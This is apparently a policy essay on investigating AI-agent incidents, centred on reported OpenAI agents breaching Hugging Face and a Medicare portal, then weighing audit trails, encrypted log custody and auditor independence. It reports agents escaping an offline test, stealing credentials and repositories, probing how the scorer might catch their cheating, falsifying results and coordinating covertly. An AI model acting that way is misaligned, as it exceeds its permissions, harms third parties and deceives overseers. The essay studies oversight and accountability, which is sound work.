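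The two August reports give different reasons for the agents' attack. OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions to the test. The investigators concluded that most already had a way to produce the answers and wanted to find out how the scorer might catch them. They based this on a review of 100 agents that joined at the height of the attack. About 60 mainly wanted information about the scorer, and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' work. An AI model sorted the agents, and the investigators had no time to check the results carefully. Even so, the disagreement is a good argument for having outsiders read the same transcripts, because an agent that steals answers calls for a different remedy than one that tries to cover up its cheating.

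They also appear to disagree about the falsified records. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use, but the investigators found false results in the transcripts OpenAI had given them. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use logs other than those transcripts, or if OpenAI was describing other tampering attempts. The question remains open because the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

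OpenAI hired CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, to validate key findings and suggest improvements, but it does not list the findings that CrowdStrike validated. OpenAI also says it retained CrowdStrike to assist its lawyers. Companies often arrange breach investigations this way because it may let them keep the results confidential in a lawsuit, though a US court ordered Capital One to hand over one such report in 2020. CrowdStrike's involvement is some reassurance that professionals looked at the evidence, but outsiders cannot tell what they looked at or whether they disagreed with anything.

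Several other companies could check parts of OpenAI's account against their own evidence. JFrog makes the software that ran on the internal server. Modal is a cloud company, and the agents had used one of its customers' applications as a base for the attack.

| What OpenAI reported | Who outside could check it | With what evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agents ran code in Hugging Face's systems and took four repositories | Hugging Face | Its own records |
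| Agents exploited unknown flaws in JFrog's software | JFrog | The flaws, which it reproduced with OpenAI |
| Agents broke into a customer's application at Modal but not into Modal's platform | Modal | Its own systems |
| Agents coordinated through a message board | METR and Redwood Research | Transcripts and messages from OpenAI |
| On 27 June on-call staff advised that the test need not stop | Nobody so far | OpenAI's internal records |
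| OpenAI's current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach | Nobody so far | OpenAI's internal records and tests |

Outsiders can most easily check the parts of OpenAI's account that involve other people's property. The company's claims about its own conduct are the hardest to check. The last claim in the table is also the one most likely to reassure customers and regulators.

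### An excellent precedent on narrow terms

METR called the exercise an excellent precedent for independent investigation, and there is a good case for that view. No law required OpenAI to cooperate, but it let outsiders read the original reasoning text of more than a thousand agents within weeks of a serious incident, while its own inquiry was still going on. It also answered their questions and increased tenfold the rate at which they could run its models.

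Critics objected to the investigation's terms. Kahn asked why the investigators had only six days and could not examine the agents' earlier escapes or OpenAI's response. He cited Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation this way.

The critics are right about the scope. All seven questions concern the agents or the test, and none covers why staff let testing continue after the June alert or why OpenAI took a week to notice the attack. OpenAI's interests and the public's are most likely to differ on those two questions. The terms also let OpenAI end the work at any point. Under the original two-day plan, the investigators would have seen less than a third of the relevant activity. They saw the rest because OpenAI agreed to supply it, and a developer with more to hide might have refused.

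Future investigators may have less readable evidence. According to Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator from Connecticut, OpenAI disclosed when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September that the model was "less monitorable". He also says that safety researchers, including some who worked on the Hugging Face investigation, had warned that technical changes in the model could make such an investigation harder to repeat. The July agents reasoned and wrote to one another in ordinary language. If later models do more of their reasoning in a form people cannot read, investigators will learn less about why an agent acted, even from a complete transcript.

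### Official demands for the records

In a letter dated 3 August, Bird and the other attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of material. These covered the intrusion, earlier unauthorised access by OpenAI's agents, internal reviews, staff complaints about safeguards, and notes that agents had reportedly left for later versions of themselves. The attorneys general warned of spoliation sanctions if OpenAI failed to preserve the material and litigation followed. They also asked the company to stop testing its models on advanced hacking.

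Such a letter makes it hard for a company to argue later that it did not expect a lawsuit. But this one arrived two weeks after OpenAI had identified its agents, when the clean-up was well advanced. OpenAI had begun wiping and reinstalling compromised machines on 20 July, and rebuilding the databases and storage around them. It preserved files from the outside account that the agents had used, but its description of the clean-up does not mention copying the machines first. Containing the agents was urgent, but a copy of each disk would have been more useful to the attorneys general than a letter sent after the wiping had begun.

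A week later Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and 28 other members of the House asked OpenAI to publish the logs and answer 23 questions by 24 August. They also wanted the prompt, the scoring incentives, and the agents' reasoning or a detailed description of it. OpenAI replied on 31 August, referring them to its conference presentation, its blog post, the METR investigation and technical reports from the companies involved.

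Casar (2026) called this insufficient. He wrote that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was not public release. OpenAI still had not said how often its models had reached the internet without permission, whether earlier tests had disconnected monitoring systems, or what had happened to the credentials and data that the agents took. He set a new deadline of 15 September.

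Casar was right that the investigation did not answer his questions, but publishing the complete logs would have been a mistake. They contain working attacks, stolen credentials and private data from Hugging Face and others. OpenAI could have published the prompt, which is far less dangerous than the logs, and shown the unredacted transcripts to congressional staff in confidence. The investigators saw enough to describe the prompt but did not reproduce it.

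In September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation and asked OpenAI for internal communications and technical records by 1 October. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports his complaint that the outside investigators had "limited visibility" into what led to the attack and what followed. OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, separately asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess its models, according to *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (ABC News, 2026).

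Blumenthal asked whether OpenAI had refused any of the investigators' requests. He also raised evidence that came from researchers rather than from OpenAI or a victim. They had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, where agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had been communicating for weeks. The researchers suggested that OpenAI had known about this by June and had cut off the agents' access.

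Those posts are valuable because OpenAI could not delete or redact them, but they are weaker evidence than they look because anyone can sign a post with OpenAI's name. To confirm who wrote them, an investigator would need to match them with transcripts from May and June, but the agreed dates left out nearly all of that period.

All these requests were letters, and a company can decide how much to say in reply. No release of the transcripts or full answer to the senators has been reported since. OpenAI has disclosed more incidents, however, and by 16 October it had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). This partly provides the count Casar wanted, but OpenAI decided which cases to include and how to describe them.

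### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered the breach first, when it reviewed its agents' past activity, and told the Australian government in September, 84 days after the event. The agency responsible then checked its own systems. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

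Unlike Hugging Face, which already had evidence of an attack and needed OpenAI to explain it, the Australian agency started with OpenAI's account and needed evidence to test it. That was possible only if both OpenAI and the agency had kept their records for nearly three months. If OpenAI had applied the 30-day limit it used for business customers' records, the transcript would have been deleted before anyone reviewed it. A portal that kept its access logs for only 60 days would have had none left to compare with OpenAI's account.

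OpenAI had no obvious reason to invent a breach, so its report was good evidence that one had occurred. The report was weaker evidence that nothing worse had happened, so the agency's check was worth making even after such a long delay. The agency could check its own portal for other logins, altered files and large downloads, but Australia still depended on OpenAI's transcripts to learn why the agent had gone there, what it did with anything it copied, and whether it had tried other government sites the same day.

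## Proposals for auditor access and independent custody of logs

Several proposals would let outsiders, such as the Australian government, rely less on a developer's own transcripts. A developer could keep fuller records, let in outside researchers after an incident, host auditors year-round, or deposit its logs with an independent body as it records them.

### Audit trails that the developer keeps

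A transcript shows what an agent did but rarely who decided to allow it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes recording human decisions and technical events in a single time-ordered log, from the choice of training data to the handling of incidents.

Small programs called emitters write the technical entries. An emitter in the training software records test results and the versions of the code and data. Another in the live service records changes to prompts, settings and tools. People enter approvals, waivers of normal controls, and attestations, such as a statement that a dataset is properly licensed. Each entry gives the person responsible, the reason, the scope and any conditions.

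Ojewale and colleagues give the example of a bank whose AI assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank needs to know which version was live, which prompt it used and who approved it, and the answers are often scattered across emails and configuration files. The trail would put those answers in order, but it would not explain why the customer got bad advice. They state that a sequence of events does not establish a cause.

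Such a trail could have helped investigators check one of the hardest claims to verify in OpenAI's account, that on-call staff advised on 27 June that the test did not need to stop. If the staff had logged that decision with a reason, and someone outside the company had held the log head, an investigator could have read what the staff thought at the time.

The researchers built only part of the design, as a small open-source Python library. It connects to popular training software, records requests to a running model, offers a form for the three kinds of decision, and stores everything in a hash chain. They describe signatures, outside timestamps and a shared ledger run by a neutral party as options, but did not build them. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the trail. That claim is too strong for the version they built, because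 a developer that held the whole chain could alter entries and rebuild it, or cut off the last ten entries, and the chain would still verify.

To protect privacy, the library stores hashes of requests and replies and at most a short preview of the text, so it could not replace a lost transcript. In the freight case, the trail might show who let the agent log in to outside servers, but not what the agent read in the old file.

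### Investigators who come in afterwards

METR published a framework for outside investigations on 28 July 2026, the day before OpenAI agreed to give it access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants developers to log agents' misbehaviour systematically and wants independent researchers to lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst cases.

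Some of METR's questions are about what happened. These resemble the seven questions it later agreed on with OpenAI, but they also cover which safeguards were active and whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. Other questions are about the cause, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fix would work.

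Answering them takes much more than a transcript. The examples in the table apply METR's list to the freight incident.

| Access | What it might show in the freight case |
|---|---|
| Complete transcripts, or the environment the agent worked in | Whether the agent realised that nobody had issued it the password |
| The model itself, to run in similar situations | Whether it would use a stray password again |
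| Interviews with staff | Why nobody had blocked logins to outside servers |
| Training data, searched by an AI model with written instructions | How often training had rewarded agents for using passwords they found |
| Retraining without some of the data, called ablation | Whether those examples had caused the habit |

METR got transcripts and interviews at OpenAI but could not run the main model. Ablation would be even harder to get, because the developer would have to retrain a frontier model, which is expensive.

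METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests starting with a narrower one. Xiyue proposes a preliminary report that separates observations from inferences, ranks the competing explanations and records any disagreement among the investigators. Xiyue also wants developers, evaluators and officials to agree on secure channels and standards of evidence before an incident occurs. OpenAI and METR settled their terms eight days after OpenAI had admitted responsibility, when OpenAI was already wiping the compromised machines.

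Investigators who arrive afterwards also depend on what the developer kept. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* describes how Anthropic found four cybersecurity tests in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the internet. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. One of the incidents happened in January 2026, and Anthropic discovered it only in August. Under a 30-day retention policy, the transcript would have been deleted months earlier.

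METR was also to investigate Anthropic's incidents, under a plan announced in September 2026. No findings had been reported by early December, so METR's other work at Anthropic is the best available guide to the terms an investigator can get there.

### Auditors who are already inside

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators continuous access like an employee's, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on the company's equipment.

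Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants to do embedded evaluation itself, but the point holds because most of the agents in the attack ran on a model that OpenAI had not released.

Resident auditors can also test the logging system before an incident occurs. METR's *Updates* describe how a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March. In the freight case, the log omitted the contents of files, and such a test might have found this while there was still time to fix it.

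Governments are starting to expect outside audits too. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Companies that signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September pledged, in Anthropic's summary, to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators". Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies had agreed to hire auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose auditors before they know what the auditors must check.

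An annual audit or a partnership may not include a right to raw records. An auditor might only read policies and interview managers, which would reveal very little about what happened on a particular night. Even with full access, an auditor who came once a year could read at most about 8 per cent of the year's runs if the developer deleted transcripts after 30 days.

Random sampling would not find rare incidents either. If each of Anthropic's four cases appeared in only one of the 481 million transcripts, an auditor who read a million at random would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of seeing any of them. Auditors therefore need to design and run their own searches.

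In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that the field is ready for audits. Cotra, who took part in the OpenAI investigation but writes in a personal capacity, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify, and that outsiders should focus on producing new evidence. This is persuasive for broad safety claims but less so for logging, because a competent auditor could now test claims such as "we keep every internal transcript for two years" and "no agent can write to its own log".

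### How much an outside body should hold

An auditor can read only the logs that exist at the time of the audit. An independent custodian would continuously receive data from the developer, which could be log heads, encrypted copies of the logs or readable copies.

Log heads take the least storage. One 32-byte head a minute adds up to about 17 megabytes a year, and the custodian learns nothing about the log's contents. The custodian would act as a witness to the log's state but could not replace a deleted transcript.

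Encrypted copies held by the custodian would survive if the developer deleted its own. For the developer with 10 million runs a day, the custodian would receive 2 terabytes a day, an average of about 185 megabits a second, well within the capacity of a commercial internet connection. Storing the encrypted copies would cost about as much as storing the developer's own. The recorder has to compress each transcript before encrypting it, because encrypted data hardly compress.

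With readable copies of the logs, the custodian could search for incidents itself and answer a victim within hours. It would also see all the developer and customer secrets in those logs. That risk is hard to justify for transcripts in general, but it may be acceptable for the approvals and waivers in an audit trail, which are short and contain fewer secrets.

A sensible division would be log heads for every run, encrypted copies of internal and high-risk runs, and readable copies of the decisions.

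### From the nightly deposit to the opened file

In this example, a non-profit custodian holds encrypted transcripts but no key to them. Three trustees (a regulator, a court-appointed lawyer, and an auditing firm) each hold a share of the private key, and any two of them can together decrypt a transcript. The developer has the matching public key, which can encrypt transcripts but not decrypt them.

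Adi Shamir, a cryptographer, published a standard way of splitting a secret in 1979. To split the number 42 so that any two of three people can recover it, choose a random multiplier, say 17, and calculate

f(x) = 42 + 17x (mod 97)

"Mod 97" means taking the remainder after dividing by 97. The trustees receive f(1) = 59, f(2) = 76 and f(3) = 93. Together, the first and third can calculate the multiplier, (93 − 59) / 2 = 17, and then the secret, 59 − 17 = 42. A trustee who knows only 59 has learned nothing about the secret, because every number from 0 to 96 is still possible. Real keys are numbers with dozens of digits or more.

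Reassembling the private key would be dangerous because whoever held it could open every file in custody. With suitable encryption, each trustee can instead use their share of the key to partially decrypt one file and pass on the result, and two of these results together are enough to open that file but no others.

On the night of the freight incident, the software that starts agent runs assigns this run the number 8,841 and reports the number to the custodian. The recorder creates a new key for the run and encrypts that key with the trustees' public key. Every minute, it encrypts the latest entries with the run's key and sends them to the custodian with a log head, and the custodian returns a signed receipt. The recorder also sends a short, readable index entry with the times and the outside addresses the agent contacted.

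The agent logs in at 02:10, and by 02:11 the custodian has a copy of the log entry about the password. The engineer who receives the alarm at 02:30 can still rewrite the developer's copy but not the custodian's.

The developer deletes its transcript on day 30. On day 34, the freight company sends the custodian the time of the login and its server's address. The custodian finds run 8,841 in the index, suspends that file's scheduled deletion and tells the company which developer to pursue. A judge hears the developer's objections and orders this one run opened.

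The lawyer and the auditing firm apply their shares to open the file on a computer with no network connection, and a technician checks that its entries reproduce the log heads from that night. An investigator reads it with one of the developer's engineers there to explain the format. The company receives the entries about its server and the passage of the old file that contained the password, but not the rest of the customer's data.

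Every party could still do something wrong:

| Party | What it holds | What it could still do wrong | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own copy and the public key | Keep a run away from the recorder, or deposit false or scrambled text | Test openings and other people's records |
| Custodian | Encrypted files, log heads and the index | Lose files, leak the index or deny having a file | A second custodian, and the developer's receipts |
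| Trustees | One key share each | Refuse to help, or conspire to read a file | Any two are enough, but conspirators also need the custodian's files |
| Judge | Power to order an opening | Order far too much | Appeal before the opening |
| Investigator | The opened file | Leak it or misread it | The offline room and a second reader |

Test openings would catch a developer that routinely deposited scrambled text, but probably not one that falsified a single run.

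An index covering several developers would be valuable in itself. Hugging Face cut off the agents that attacked it but learned whose they were only a week later. With such an index, it might have found out the same day. But OpenAI's agents had escaped a system meant to keep them offline, so an index compiled from approved connections could have missed them. The index would have to be compiled from connections recorded by equipment at the edge of the developer's network.

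### What each design would fix

| Failure | Developer's audit trail | Investigation afterwards | Resident auditor | Log heads held outside | Encrypted copies held outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody recorded the event | Adds decisions that transcripts omit | Can find the gap but not fill it | Can find the gap in advance | No help | Shows only that a numbered run is missing |
| The entry was false from the start | No help | Can compare it with other records | Can test the recorder | No help | No help |
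| The record changed later | Helps only if log heads leave the company | Needs an earlier copy or log head | Needs an earlier copy or log head | Exposes the change | Exposes it and supplies the original |
| The record no longer exists | No help | No help | Can check retention in advance | Proves that it existed | Supplies it |
| The holder withheld it or described it selectively | Shows what to ask for | Helps as far as the terms allow | Helps as far as the terms allow | Exposes a trimmed log | Supplies it if a judge agrees |
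| Someone misread it | Adds context | Helps most | Helps | No help | Allows a second reading |

A resident auditor and an encrypted copy are the best combination, because the auditor can improve what goes into the record and the copy protects it afterwards. Neither gives much protection against a developer that deliberately feeds its recorder false entries, so a counterpart record is still needed.

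### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays

A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of an alternative in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had been hiring the auditors who measured their pollution. The experiment assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. Auditors under the new system reported more truthfully, and their factories then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment achieved alone. There may also be too few qualified auditors for frontier AI to assign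 them at random.

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing payment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for an eleven-week assessment at Anthropic, though it used free tokens, mostly to analyse data. According to its *Updates*, METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it can risk displeasing a developer.

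Operational independence is harder to achieve. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. But METR's team works in Anthropic's building, on Anthropic's computers, and would have to stop if the company took the computers back.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close to the company socially, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant would normally be disqualified from auditing a person they had lived with or dated.

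The social ties are a weakness, but they are hard to avoid because few people can interpret an agent's transcript. Publishing these ties helps, and so would including people from other fields on the teams. The objection about authority is stronger. Amodei compared the new evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisor. Any company participating in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* could have withdrawn partway through for any reason.

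The scope of an audit needs as much attention as payment. If the developer must approve every question, it can exclude embarrassing ones without publicly refusing anything. A simple remedy would be for auditors to publish what they asked to examine and what the developer declined to show them.

### Who redacts and publishes

Anthropic's terms for outside reviewers changed during 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication and redact anything, though it did neither. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company gave up its veto under the October arrangement but can still require some redactions.

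Anthropic soon used this right to remove a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerns the pace of research rather than an incident. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

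The later team had better terms, but its report was more heavily redacted, probably because the team had spent weeks working with internal data, while the earlier reviewers had seen only Anthropic's own risk report. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of a developer's openness.

When a report is redacted, it matters whether readers are told that something is missing and whether an outsider has judged the reasons. In a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted original and assessed the redactions against four criteria, including their scope. The *Frontier Risk Report* was less strict. In it, METR noted redactions only where it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and some supporting detail was left out without notice.

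Cotra would publish as much of the evidence as possible, partly so that other scientists can judge the evaluators. If an auditor published only a verdict, nobody could tell whether the investigation had been careful or lenient toward the developer. Incident evidence should be easier to publish than training methods, because much of it concerns the victim's systems and the victim can agree to release it. If the developer and the auditor disagree about a redaction, a judge or regulator who can read the passage should decide.

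### Theft, privacy and trade secrets

Each extra copy of the logs could be stolen, and attackers already target auditors. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had not reached anything sensitive. A custodian with readable transcripts from several developers would attract much more capable attackers.

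Encrypted custody answers most of this objection. To read a transcript, a thief would have to break into the custodian and two trustees, while the developer may still hold the same transcript in readable form. A thief could still steal the encrypted files and wait for a way to break the encryption, so the custodian should delete files on schedule and use methods designed to resist quantum computers.

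Users have a stronger complaint, because they never agreed to a second copy of their conversations. A custody scheme could begin with developers' internal runs, where privacy is less of an obstacle. For consumer chats, the custodian might need to hold only the log heads. If someone asks for a run to be erased, the custodian could destroy the locked key for that run. It should record who asked, and refuse the request while the run is in dispute. The index would still reveal which outside services an agent had contacted, which could be sensitive for a hospital or a bank.

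Reading rooms protect trade secrets by letting investigators examine transcripts without taking them away. A room on the developer's premises is convenient, but the developer controls its computers. The publishers suing OpenAI say they lost work they had done when OpenAI's engineers erased one such machine. A room run by the custodian would keep the computers out of the developer's control.

A secure enclave, a protected area inside a processor, can let an auditor search transcripts without anyone reading them. The auditor writes a program, the developer inspects it, and attestation shows that the enclave is running that program. The enclave releases only the answer. This method works well for narrow questions, such as whether any run contacted the freight company's server between 02:00 and 02:30. It is poorly suited to open-ended investigations, because auditors may need to read transcripts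 to learn what to look for, as METR partly did at OpenAI. The number of questions must also be limited, because someone who asked enough of them could reconstruct the text.

Staged disclosure gives different people different information at different times. Xiyue would tell the public that an investigation was under way, who was leading it and when to expect news. Evaluators and officials would see much more, but only people who needed a working exploit to repair the flaw would receive it. Withholding any information would require a specific risk to justify it and a later review. In the freight case, the company could learn at once whose agent had logged in, while the public might wait for technical details until the developer had fixed the fault.

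### Whether developers would still cooperate

As long as access is a favour, harsh treatment of companies that volunteer could teach others to stay silent.

Independent custody makes it harder for a developer to cooperate only when the evidence is favourable, because the developer has already deposited its logs. But a developer that joined a custody scheme alone would take on costs and legal risks that its rivals avoided. Few are likely to join unless a law, an insurer or a large customer requires all of them to.

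A legal duty could also backfire. If developers had to deposit whatever they recorded, the easiest way to comply would be to record less, much as carmakers could avoid the crash-recorder standard by leaving the recorder out. So the law would have to specify what a transcript must contain before requiring developers to deposit one.
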